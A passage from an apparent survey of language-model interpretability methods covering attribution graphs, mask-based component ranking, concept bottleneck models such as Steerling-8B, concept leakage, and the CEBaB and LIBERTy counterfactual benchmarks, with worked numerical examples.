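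A graph can be right about the general mechanism and wrong about the details. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph had one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the size and computed the last digit from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the answer was 91. The results supported the separation between the two kinds of path, but the graph did not predict the exact digit.

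### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimated, by their own judgement, that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the published cases as successes, not as a representative sample. By March 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and their colleagues had described several reasons for the failures.

Error nodes can account for a large part of the output. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a replacement score, the share of influence that starts at the words of the prompt rather than at error nodes. It is 0.9 in the toy graph. In a graph of the 18-layer model predicting "telephone" after a prompt about examiner interviews, it was 0.61, so 39% of the influence came from error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, the score was only 0.37. Haiku refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled letters, but nearly all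 of the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led to the refusal.

The graphs also don't explain attention. They show that information moved from one position to another, but not why the model attended to the earlier position. For example, one prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph traces the next word, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally", but leaves out the essential step, which is that the model attended to that word because it followed the earlier "Aunt".

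The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. The graph traced the answer "B" to the label of that option but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. For prompts like these, the graph explains little more than a word heatmap would. Ameisen and colleagues had to investigate further by hand to find three features that were active on correct options and played a crucial part.

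One possible solution is to attribute attention to pairs of features, because the attention between two positions depends on a product of their representations. However, 235 active features at each position would give about 55,000 pairs for every two positions. Ameisen and colleagues suggested that learned features for the attention layers could make this more manageable.

A graph normally includes only active features, although a feature's absence can also matter. Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that these features would otherwise have been active. Lindsey and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing his name with an invented one, "Michael Batkin".

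Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", but no feature was active for all of them. They deal with this by grouping features, which takes time and depends on a person's judgement. Grouping may also reduce the instability seen in sparse autoencoders.

### Tools for open models

Training a transcoder takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimated about 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor for the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and about 3,844 hours for the nine-billion-parameter version. Once the transcoder is trained, an experienced researcher can usually understand the main mechanism in a graph within one or two hours, if the method works for that prompt.

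Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that generates attribution graphs for popular models with public weights, and a viewer hosted by Neuronpedia. The library, *circuit-tracer*, works with transcoders that others have already trained, so most users avoid the largest expense, which is training their own. Users can also set features to chosen values and observe the output, repeating tests like the swap of Texas for California on other models.

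### Ranking components with gradients or learned masks

The edges of an attribution graph are a type of gradient, and gradients can give a wrong estimate of the effect of replacing a component. An alternative is a learned mask, which assigns each component a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these numbers so that the model still gives the right answer with only some of its components intact. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) compares both approaches with a new mask method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark.

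Their method requires pairs of prompts with different answers, such as one about Dallas and one about Oakland. It runs the model on the Dallas prompt and mixes each component's value with its value from the Oakland prompt:

$$h^{*} = \alpha\, h + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{Oakland}}, \qquad \alpha = \sigma(s + c_k)$$

Here $h$ is the value the component computes in the altered run, $s$ is its learned score, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $c_k$ makes the mask values of all components add up to $k$, the number of components to keep. With scores of 2, 0 and −2, the mask values are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for $k = 1$, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for $k = 2$.

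Each training step draws a number of components $k$ at random and adjusts the scores to preserve the answer to the Dallas prompt. This produces a single ranking that should work for any $k$, whereas older mask methods need a separate training run for each one.

To test a ranking, one keeps the top $k$ components and gives all the others their values from the contrasting prompt. Let $D_k$ be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the contrasting one. Faithfulness on this benchmark is

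$$\mathrm{Faith}(k) = \frac{D_k - D_0}{D_{\text{all}} - D_0}$$

where $D_0$ is the difference with no components kept and $D_{\text{all}}$ is the difference in the intact model. The main metric, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against the share of components kept. A random ranking gets about 0.25 just because faithfulness rises from near 0 to 1 between half of the components and all of them.

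The benchmark has twelve combinations of model and task. The four models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, and the tasks include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and identifying who receives something in a sentence. Matryoshka Attribution scored 5.6 on the official leaderboard, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up, when the components were the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. On the public test set, it significantly outperformed every method that Arora and colleagues tested, both for connections and for whole heads and blocks.

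However, subsets that reproduced the intact model's logit difference at every size would score only about 1. A score of 5.6 means the selected components favour the correct answer several times more strongly than the whole model does, probably because the selection leaves out components that work against that answer. This shows that the method finds components that support the answer, but not that they reproduce the model's behaviour accurately, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg mean by faithfulness.

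Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the logit difference has no upper limit and that CPR gives most of its weight to large subsets. They therefore add a metric called compactness, which measures how often the correct answer still scores higher than the contrasting one. The metric is averaged over subset sizes on a logarithmic scale, so small subsets count for more.

Matryoshka Attribution scored higher than Integrated Gradients on compactness for some types of component and slightly lower for others. Drawing small values of $k$ more often during training put it ahead but lowered its CPR somewhat. Older mask methods trained for one size had high CPR but lower compactness than even a simple product of gradient and activation difference. Training them at many sizes improved both metrics, but they still scored below Matryoshka Attribution and needed about 50 times as much compute. Whether older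 masks or gradients rank components better therefore depends on the metric.

The weaker gradient methods gave results similar to Matryoshka Attribution's for attention heads but not for MLP blocks. Avoiding gradients through the MLPs may therefore be one advantage of transcoders.

The leaderboard score doesn't cover sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues tested those separately with Llama 3.1 8B, on additional tasks that included subject–verb agreement and more arithmetic. They scored each feature at each token position and gave the autoencoder's error its own score. Matryoshka Attribution again had the highest average CPR and was again close to Integrated Gradients on compactness. These scores apply to a whole dataset of similar prompts, so they can't show which features mattered for a single prompt.

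## Language models built to predict through named concepts

All the methods described so far look for concepts in a model that has already been trained. Ordinary training doesn't require a model to compute with concepts that people can name, so these methods may find patterns that are unstable, that people can't interpret, or that the model doesn't use. An alternative is to choose the concepts first and train the model to predict through them.

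### The concept bottleneck

Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. It splits a prediction into two steps:

$$c = \phi(x), \qquad y = \psi(c)$$

The first function turns the input $x$ into a list of scores $c$, one per named concept. The second, $\psi$, computes the prediction $y$ from these scores alone. If $\psi$ is linear, a concept's contribution is its score multiplied by a weight. Training requires concept labels as well as correct answers, because one loss compares the scores with the concept labels and another compares the prediction with the correct answer.

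Concept labels are expensive if people have to write them. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) produced them automatically for text classifiers. They asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class, which gave 208 for film reviews and 248 for Yelp reviews. A sentence-embedding model then scored how similar each training text was to each concept. Many of these scores were wrong, so the team used each text's class label to correct them, setting a concept's score to zero if it was negative or if ChatGPT had listed the concept for a class other than the text's own.

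A concept layer on top of RoBERTa is trained to reproduce the scores, and a linear layer then predicts the class from a few concepts. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary RoBERTa | Bottleneck, uncorrected scores | Bottleneck, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 94.6 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| Yelp reviews | 97.8 | 93.1 | 98.1 |
| AG News | 95.1 | 90.1 | 94.5 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 99.2 | 98.3 | 99.3 |

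With corrected scores, the bottleneck reduced performance by at most 0.6 points and slightly improved it on two datasets. Without the correction, it reduced performance by 0.9 to 5 points.

The correction may also have changed what the concepts mean. Suppose a Yelp reviewer loves the lobster but gives a negative review because of the price. If "amazing flavors" is on the list for positive reviews, its corrected score is zero, although the review contains it. The layer then learns something closer to "amazing flavors in a positive review". The correction probably fixes mistakes too, since an embedding model can easily rate "bland flavors" as similar to "amazing flavors". The accuracy figures don't show how much of the improvement comes from better concepts and how much from the class information they now contain.

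Sun and colleagues also removed the concept "overpriced" from the Yelp classifier, which changed its predictions for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate model classified 79% of these reviews as strongly implying that something was overpriced. It may have misclassified the other 564, or the "overpriced" neuron may have responded to something else in them.

Generating text is harder, because no list of concepts determines the next word. Sun and colleagues used Llama 3 8B and added unnamed neurons alongside the concept layer, which let the model largely bypass the concepts. When they increased the activation of the neuron for one of four news topics, only 52% of the generated texts were about that topic. They then trained the unnamed neurons so that a linear classifier could no longer detect the concept in them, and the figure rose to 85%.

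The concept-based model's Yelp reviews were somewhat less fluent than those from an ordinary fine-tuned Llama. Their perplexity, which measures how poorly a second language model predicts the text, was 13.0, compared with 6.6 for Llama's. Sun and colleagues consider the two models similar on this measure, since disfluent text can score around 500.

### Steerling-8B

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, applied the idea to a general language model and included the concepts from the start of training. Their model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion model with eight billion parameters. It learns to fill in masked tokens and writes text one 64-token block at a time. The team at Guide Labs trained it on 1.2 trillion tokens of web text, academic writing, mathematics and code, then on 150 billion more in a second stage.

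The team found no suitable list of concepts for so much text, so they built one. A language model wrote 14 million different short tags for 44 million passages. The team grouped these tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final list had 33,732 named concepts, including about 130 labels for tone and similar properties. A smaller model then labelled all 11 billion passages in the training data.

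The names fit their concepts reasonably well. Annotators shown only the most characteristic words from a concept's passages found a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and only noise in 17%. In blind ratings of 34 concepts, the automatic names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit with the words, compared with 3.50 for names written by people. The labels on individual passages are noisier. An automated judge rated their relevance at 2.94 out of 5 on average for passages held out from the labelling model's training.

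Both tests concern the training labels. To check the finished model, Madsen and colleagues looked at the words that each concept's learned vector promotes most. A language model rated how well these words matched the concept's name, and the average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

### Splitting a logit into exact parts

The concept module sits between the last layer and the output layer. It splits the hidden representation $h$ into three parts:

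$$\bar h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat k = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat u = \sum_j u_j U_j$$

Each named concept $i$ has an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1 and a learned vector $K_i$. The second part works the same way but uses about 101,000 unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels or names. The residual $\varepsilon = h - \hat k - \hat u$ contains whatever the other two parts leave out. Because the output layer is linear, the logit of a word $y$ splits in the same way:

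$$\ell_y = W_y \cdot \hat k \;+\; W_y \cdot \hat u \;+\; W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

where $W_y$ is the word's row in the output matrix.

In an example with invented numbers, the model has to fill in the last word of "The club celebrated a late ...", and $h$ is (3, 2). The output row is (2, 1) for "goal" and (1, 2) for "deal".

| Part | Activation × vector | Contribution to "goal" | Contribution to "deal" | Difference |
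|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football (named) | 0.9 × (2, 0) | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Finance (named) | 0.1 × (0, 4) | 0.4 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Unknown concept | 0.5 × (2, 2) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Residual | (0.2, 0.6) | 1.0 | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Total | (3, 2) | 8.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |

The contributions to "goal" add up to 8, the same result as multiplying (3, 2) by (2, 1) directly. The last column is more useful for explaining the choice of word, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. The unknown concept contributes 3 of the 8 points for "goal" but does not favour it over "deal".

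Steerling reports contributions for a passage, or chunk, rather than for single words. For a named concept, it adds up

$$\Gamma_i = \sum_{t \in \text{chunk}} k_{i,t}\,(W_{y_t} \cdot K_i)$$

where $y_t$ is the word produced at position $t$. If football contributes 3.6 to "goal" and 1.1 and −0.2 to two other words, its total for the three is 4.5. This matches the training labels, which apply to whole passages. The training loss rewards the model for detecting football somewhere in a labelled passage, without fixing which word should activate it.

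### How much the concepts carry, and what they cost

Madsen and colleagues measure the share of the output that comes from concepts by dividing the sum of the absolute values of the first two terms by the sum for all three. In the example, this gives (4 + 3) / 8, or 87.5%. For Steerling, the average is 87.6%, which leaves 12.4% for the residual. The measure counts both named and unknown concepts, but a user can directly read only the named ones, which account for half of the logit in the example.

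Taking absolute values can also exaggerate the concepts' share. If the named concepts contribute 5, the unknown ones −5 and the residual 1, the concepts' measured share is 91%, even though their contributions cancel and the logit equals the residual.

Without the residual, the share would be 100% by definition. The team tried removing the residual from a smaller model, but performance fell so much that they kept it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a 2026 paper on bottlenecks in general, also describes a substantial loss of performance when the prediction can use only the bottleneck.

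Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling scored within about 10% of the benchmark average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. This is a respectable result, but it doesn't show how much the concepts affect performance, because the models also differ in their data and training method. After the first training stage, Steerling scored only 29.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing would score 25%. The team blamed a training schedule that masked too many words. In a trial, training on 10 billion tokens of a better data mixture with less masking raised the score to 41.6%.

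Their scaling experiments are a fairer comparison because they trained small models with and without the concept module on the same data. They conclude that the module raises loss by the same small amount at every scale. In the fitted curves, loss falls faster with the module, but the team acknowledges that this is probably because the full list of concepts holds back the smallest models. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a ten-million-parameter backbone and 4% in Steerling. This distortion also makes it hard to infer from the slopes how much the module raises loss in large models.

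### What exactness leaves open

The sum is exact partly because the residual is defined to make up any difference. In normal use, $\bar h$ therefore equals $h$, and the output layer receives the same vector as it would without the concept module. Splitting $h$ along random directions and adding a residual would give an equally exact sum, as would using the features of a sparse autoencoder together with its error term.

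Steerling's split is more meaningful than a random one because of its training, which rewards activations that match the concept labels, randomly drops the residual and teaches the unknown concepts to represent what the named ones miss. Because the split is exact, one can predict precisely what an edit at this final step will do. Setting football to zero lowers the logit of "goal" by exactly 3.6 if the residual stays fixed. If one recomputes the residual after the edit, it absorbs the change and the logit stays at 8.

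The sum also covers only what happens after the last layer has computed $h$. It can show that the football concept contributed to the prediction of "goal", but not how the earlier layers produced that concept. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

Their steering test shows how different those earlier layers can be. To steer the model towards a concept, they added its vector to the hidden representations at several layers. After the first training stage, this produced the target concept more strongly than a prompt did, scoring 1.07 out of 2 compared with 0.91. But text quality was much lower, at 0.97 compared with 1.59. The method also failed on less frequent concepts, about a third of which never activated at any strength. The team attributes this to the lack of such additions in training, and included a phase in the second stage to address it.

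Steerling still relies on token attribution for the step from words to output, using Integrated Gradients with the mask token as the baseline. This token appeared constantly in training as a sign of missing information, so it is a better baseline than an all-zero vector. Training includes only the two ends of the path from the mask to the word, not the blends in between, although Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path as resembling the model's training inputs.

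### Concept leakage

Even an exact contribution can mislead if the concept's activation carries information beyond what its name describes, a problem called concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The calculated effect of removing the concept would still be correct, but removing it would also remove information about gender.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information about the label $y$ that the predicted concepts $\hat c$ add to the true concepts $c$:

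$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

$H$ is the remaining uncertainty, in bits if the logarithms are base 2. Suppose half of the reviews that praise the acting are positive and half are negative. Knowing that a review praises the acting then leaves one bit of uncertainty about its label. Now suppose the model gives this concept a score of 0.9 in the positive reviews and 0.8 in the negative ones. The concept is perfectly accurate if any score above 0.5 counts as present, but the output layer can determine the label from the difference between 0.9 and 0.8, so the leakage is one bit.

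Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which requires each activation to encode its concept but doesn't prevent it from encoding other information. An activation could even encode the entire input and still satisfy the objective.

High accuracy through a bottleneck is weak evidence that the predictions depend on the named concepts, because the concept scores can carry other information. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a model trained to recognise the concepts "is 4" and "is 5" in pictures of handwritten digits. The true concept labels should have given no help in telling odd digits from even ones, but the predicted probabilities contained much more information than the two concepts. Even random concepts leaked information, and the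 leakage grew with the number of concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) also reports that bottlenecks trained on random words were much more accurate than chance.

The evidence from language models is less direct. Sun and colleagues used the class label to correct their concept scores, and those scores are a likely source of leakage, though the paper does not present them that way. In Steerling, the statistical overlap between named and unknown concepts rose sharply in the last third of the first training stage. When two parts carry the same information, dividing credit between them is partly arbitrary. None of the Steerling paper's four interpretability metrics measures how much extra information a named concept's activation contains. With 33,732 concepts, small shifts in many activations could together encode a good deal of information that no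 single concept's name describes.

One remedy is to train the output layer on the true concept labels, so that it never learns to use extra information in the predicted scores. Steerling uses only the true labels at the start of training, then gradually reduces their share to half. Another remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the output layer. In the acting example, 0.9 and 0.8 both become 1, which removes the leakage.

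Almudévar and colleagues instead add a penalty for differences between texts that contain the same concept. For yes-or-no concepts, it has the form

$$\gamma \sum_j (z_j - 3s_j)^2$$

where $z_j$ is the concept's activation before conversion to a probability, $s_j$ is 1 if the text contains the concept and −1 if it doesn't, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. This pulls the activation towards 3 in every text that praises the acting, whether or not the review is positive.

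Preventing leakage through the concepts can leave the information another route to the prediction. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found almost no leakage in one type of image model, but only because that model predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts. A language model with a residual can similarly predict through the residual instead of its named concepts, so a low leakage score would mean little without a measure of how much those concepts contribute on their own.

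All three remedies also depend on accurate concept labels. If the label for "amazing flavors" is zero in every negative review, then rounding the scores, training on the labels or adding the penalty would only make the concept follow the review's overall verdict more closely.

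## CEBaB and LIBERTy: comparing explanations with measured causal effects

Many of the tests described so far edit a model's hidden representations, which can remove too much or produce an unrealistic vector. Another approach is to change the text itself, for example by rewriting a restaurant review so that the waiter is friendly instead of rude. Running the model on both versions shows how much its output changes, and a faithful explanation should predict that change.

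*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is the first large collection of such text pairs written by people. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) uses an explicit causal model and GPT-4o instead of human writers.

### Effects, errors and rankings

Let $f(x)$ be the model's label probabilities for a text $x$, and let $\tilde{x}$ be a counterfactual text in which one concept has changed from $c$ to $c'$. The individual causal concept effect is the difference between the two outputs:

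$$\mathrm{ICaCE}_f(x, c \to c') = f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)$$

The average causal concept effect (CaCE) is the mean of these differences over many texts. Individual effects are the reference for local explanations, and average effects for global ones.

Error distance measures how far an explanation's estimate is from the measured effect. Toker and colleagues average three distances between the two vectors: the ordinary (Euclidean) distance, 1 minus their cosine similarity, which ignores length, and the difference between their lengths, which ignores direction.

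Suppose a model sorts job applicants into "not recommended", "potential hire" and "recommended", and gives one CV the probabilities (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). If the applicant had a master's degree instead of a bachelor's, the probabilities would be (0.1, 0.5, 0.4). If the applicant had not volunteered, they would be (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The table compares the effects of these two changes with estimates from an explanation invented for this example.

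| Change | Measured effect | Estimate | Euclidean | Cosine | Length | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher degree | (−0.3, 0.1, 0.2) | (−0.2, 0, 0.2) | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| No volunteering | (0.1, 0, −0.1) | (0, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.21 |

The average error distance is about 0.15.

Many explanations give importance scores on their own scale rather than estimates of changes in probability. Order-faithfulness therefore only tests whether they put the effects in the right order. It subtracts the second measured effect from the first, does the same with the estimates, and gives the fraction of labels for which the two differences have the same sign. Here the measured difference is (−0.4, 0.1, 0.3) and the estimated difference is (−0.2, −0.1, 0.3). The signs agree for two of the three labels, so the score is 0.67. Multiplying both estimates by ten would not change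 the score.

Guessing the order gives 0.5 on average if there are no ties. An explanation that often gives two changes the same score can do worse, because a difference of zero matches neither a positive nor a negative one.

### Restaurant reviews edited by people

Abraham and colleagues started with 2,299 reviews from the restaurant website OpenTable. They asked crowd workers to change only what a review conveyed about the food, service, ambiance or noise. In a simplified example from the paper, the original is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter". One edit makes the waiter friendly and another leaves him out. With the originals, this produced 15,089 texts. Based on five other judgements per text, 99% of the edits achieved their goal. Workers also rated each text from one to five stars.

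The pairs are useful even without an explanation method. For a BERT model trained to predict the stars, changing the food from bad to good raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars on average, close to the 1.84-star rise in human ratings. The same change in service raised the prediction by 1.42 stars but human ratings by only 0.98, so the model gave service too much weight.

Abraham and colleagues used matching as a baseline for the explanation methods. To estimate the effect of a friendlier waiter, they looked for another real review with good food, good ambiance, good service and no mention of noise, and compared the model's predictions for the two reviews. The second review could be about a different restaurant and share hardly any words with the first.

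They tested this baseline against six methods:

- CONEXP takes the difference between the average predictions for reviews with the old and the new concept value.
- S-Learner fits a regression that predicts the model's output from the four concept values.
- INLP is the repeated linear erasure that Elazar and colleagues used on BERT.
- CausaLM retrains the language model so that its representations no longer contain the concept.
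- TCAV and ConceptSHAP, which both work with concept vectors, had to be adapted to give an estimate for a single review.

The table gives the distances for BERT, where lower is better. The random explainer subtracts one random set of probabilities from another.

| Method | Cosine | Euclidean | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching baseline | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
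| INLP | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| CONEXP | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Random explainer | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

No method clearly beat the baseline on all three distances, and most did worse on all of them. Abraham and colleagues call for better explanation methods, but they also point out that the baseline, S-Learner and CONEXP had information about which way the concept would change, which the other four methods lacked.

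This probably explains TCAV's cosine distance of 1.00. The measured effects of making a waiter friendly and making him rude are exact opposites. If TCAV's vector for service is nearly the same in both cases and has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with one effect, it has a similarity of about −0.8 with the other. The distances are then about 0.2 and 1.8, which average 1. A method that produces the same vector for both changes will therefore score about 1 on a test that includes both, however well the vector captures service.

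INLP has less of a problem with this, because erasing service removes praise from a favourable review and a complaint from an unfavourable one, so the direction of the effect depends on the review. However, INLP's good result on cosine distance did not carry over to GPT-2, where it also scored 1.00.

The edits add some error. In 176 cases, two edits of the same review had the same goal, and most of these pairs were within one star of each other. A one-star error matters more for noise than for food, because the average effect of noise on the model was only 0.75 stars.

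### Counterfactuals written by a language model

A language model may be able to write counterfactual texts, as people can. The explanation is then the difference between the predictions of the model being explained on the original text and on the generated one. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) tested this on the restaurant reviews in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*.

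Their prompt names the concept to change and the concepts to keep fixed. The choice of what to keep fixed depends on a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts affect which. Confounders, which affect both the concept being changed and the text, must stay the same. Mediators, through which the concept affects the text, may have to change too. In one of their examples, a bad cough can cause a sore throat, so a patient's message rewritten without the cough might also lose the sore throat.

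Averaged over five models and the three distances, ChatGPT's counterfactuals had an error of 0.30 when the prompt included three examples. T5, a smaller model trained on the human edits, had an error of 0.28. Abraham and colleagues' matching baseline had an error of 0.58, and using a random review with the desired concept value gave 0.66. Gat and colleagues also trained a matching method on ChatGPT's edits. Its error was 0.52, and it was up to 1,000 times faster than generating new text. Averaging over ten counterfactuals or ten matches improved every method.

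They also introduced order-faithfulness, which requires an explanation to rank effects correctly. They proved that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always rank average effects correctly if the approximate counterfactuals give the same expected prediction as real ones. The theorem can't establish whether ChatGPT's edits meet this condition. It also shows that for any method that uses only observed data, one can construct a slightly different situation with a hidden confounder in which the method ranks two effects wrongly.

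A second benchmark used tweets, and GPT-4 wrote the reference counterfactuals. ChatGPT's edits again had a lower average error than the best matching method (0.39 compared with 0.59). But agreement between two related language models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, as Gat and colleagues caution.

### Changing the concept before the text exists

A worker who changes one aspect of a review normally leaves the others alone, even if they would have changed as well. LIBERTy instead changes a concept in a structural causal model, a set of equations that generates the facts from which GPT-4o writes each text. For example, the level of education in a CV is

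$$E = \mathrm{round}\bigl(0.4\,(R + A + G) + \varepsilon_E\bigr)$$

limited to the range from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate). $R$, $A$ and $G$ are numerical codes for race, age group and gender, and $\varepsilon_E$ is random noise that stands for everything else about the applicant.

Suppose a woman's three codes add up to 3 and her noise value is 0.1. The formula gives 1.3, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. If she were a man, her gender code would be 1 instead of 0. With the other two codes and the noise unchanged, the formula gives 1.7, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. Education also affects work experience, social status, volunteering and certificates, so these may change too.

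GPT-4o then writes a text for each set of facts. Both texts use the same template, which is an outline based on real personal statements, and the same persona, which includes details such as a reason for choosing the career. The template and persona keep the two texts similar and add variety to the dataset. Toker and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero so that random word choices don't cause the differences between the texts.

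They built three datasets with texts of 310 to 350 words on average.

| Dataset | Labels to predict | Causal graph | Text pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with nurses | no, verbal or physical violence at work | seven concepts, such as gender and department, affect the label and often each other | 1,317 |
| Posts about symptoms | migraine, sinusitis or influenza | the disease affects seven symptoms, and two of these also affect headache | 932 |
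| CV statements | not recommended, potential hire or recommended | race, gender and age affect education, which affects the label directly and through other concepts | 998 |

The test covers five models. Toker and colleagues trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen model on 1,500 texts per dataset, and used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o without training them. The explanation methods could learn from 500 other texts but not from any counterfactuals.

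### The methods and their scores

Five of the eight methods use matching. They select the three texts most similar to the original from those that already have the new concept value, and average the differences in the model's output. They differ in how they measure similarity. Two compare predicted concept values, one by looking for an exact match and the other by comparing the predicted probabilities. The other three compare text representations from a general sentence encoder, a DeBERTa not trained for the task, or a DeBERTa trained to predict the dataset's label.

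A sixth method prompts Gemini 1.5 Pro to write counterfactuals. ConceptSHAP, which here assigns importance scores to TCAV-style vectors, appears only in the global test.

The remaining method is LEACE, the erasure technique that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues applied to BERT. *LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest edit that removes all correlation between a representation and a concept:

$$h' = h - \Sigma^{1/2} P\,\Sigma^{+1/2}(h - \mu)$$

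Here $\mu$ is the average representation and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. The factor $\Sigma^{+1/2}$ rescales the space so that the representations vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the part related to the concept, and $\Sigma^{1/2}$ reverses the rescaling. For a yes-or-no concept, this removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes.

In a simple case where no rescaling is needed, texts that mention dizziness have the average representation (3, 1), and an equal number of texts that don't mention it have the average (1, 1). The overall average is then (2, 1), and the concept direction is (1, 0). LEACE moves a text from (3.5, 2) to (2, 2). If we know that the text mentions dizziness, a second version of the method can subtract only the typical effect of dizziness, (1, 0). This gives (2.5, 2) and preserves more of the individual text.

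Toker and colleagues estimated a symptom's effect by comparing the model's output before and after erasing the symptom with LEACE. They used LEACE only on the symptom data, because a symptom can be absent but every applicant has an age. The table gives the average local scores, and its LEACE results cover only that dataset and the three trained models.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
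|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained on the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, exact concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, DeBERTa without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |

LEACE and the generated counterfactuals ranked effects no better than guessing would if there were no ties. The choice of dataset does not explain the gap between LEACE and the best method. On the symptom data, matching with the trained encoder had an average error of 0.29 and an order-faithfulness of 0.79 for the same three models.

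In the global test, each method ranks the concepts by overall importance. Matching with the trained encoder ordered 86% of concept pairs correctly for the nurse interviews, 88% for the symptoms and 78% for the CVs. ConceptSHAP ordered 44%, 33% and 45% correctly. A random ranking without ties would get 50% on average, but seven concepts form only 21 pairs, so a single random ranking typically deviates from 50% by about 16 points. ConceptSHAP's scores, though below 50%, are therefore compatible with guessing.

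ConceptSHAP also scores concepts by how much they contribute to accuracy, while the benchmark measures how much the model's output changes when a concept changes. A concept that often makes predictions worse could therefore rank low in ConceptSHAP and high in the benchmark.

### Problems with the LEACE result

The LEACE scores are weaker evidence about erasure than they seem. Erasing dizziness moves a text to the overall average, (2, 1) in the simple example, rather than to the average for texts without dizziness, (1, 1). If the rest of the model is linear, erasure produces only half the effect of removing the symptom. For a symptom present in 80% of the texts, it would produce only a fifth, because the overall average is then closer to the average for texts with the symptom. Erasure can therefore rank symptoms wrongly even if it removes exactly the right direction.

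Toker and colleagues may also have applied the method incorrectly. According to their appendix, they learned the erasure from the last layer's hidden states but applied it to the embeddings, before the first layer. A direction that stands for dizziness in the last layer may mean something completely different in the embeddings. If the appendix is accurate, the test would have to be repeated with the erasure applied at the layer where it was learned.

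### Why generated counterfactuals did worse

On CEBaB's restaurant reviews, language models' edits had about half the error of matching, but in LIBERTy they did worse than every form of matching. Toker and colleagues argue that human workers and language models both make small edits to a text, so CEBaB mainly tested how well a model imitates human editing. In LIBERTy, changing one concept can change others, so an editor who changes only an applicant's gender will miss the resulting change in education.

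This explanation doesn't fit the results for the individual datasets. Five of the seven symptoms in the medical data affect no other concept, so a small edit should work best there. Yet the generated counterfactuals scored worst on this dataset, with an error of 0.67 and an order-faithfulness of 0.36. With Llama, order-faithfulness was only 0.10, which would require the edits to reverse most of the effects or to create ties by leaving many predictions unchanged. Ties seem more likely, but checking this would require inspecting Gemini's edits.

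The choice of prompt made a smaller difference. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts on the CV data and used the one they describe as the best, which listed confounders and mediators separately. But in their results, a prompt that listed all the concepts together did slightly better, with an error of 0.54 instead of 0.57 and an order-faithfulness of 0.58 instead of 0.54. It still did worse than matching on the trained encoder.

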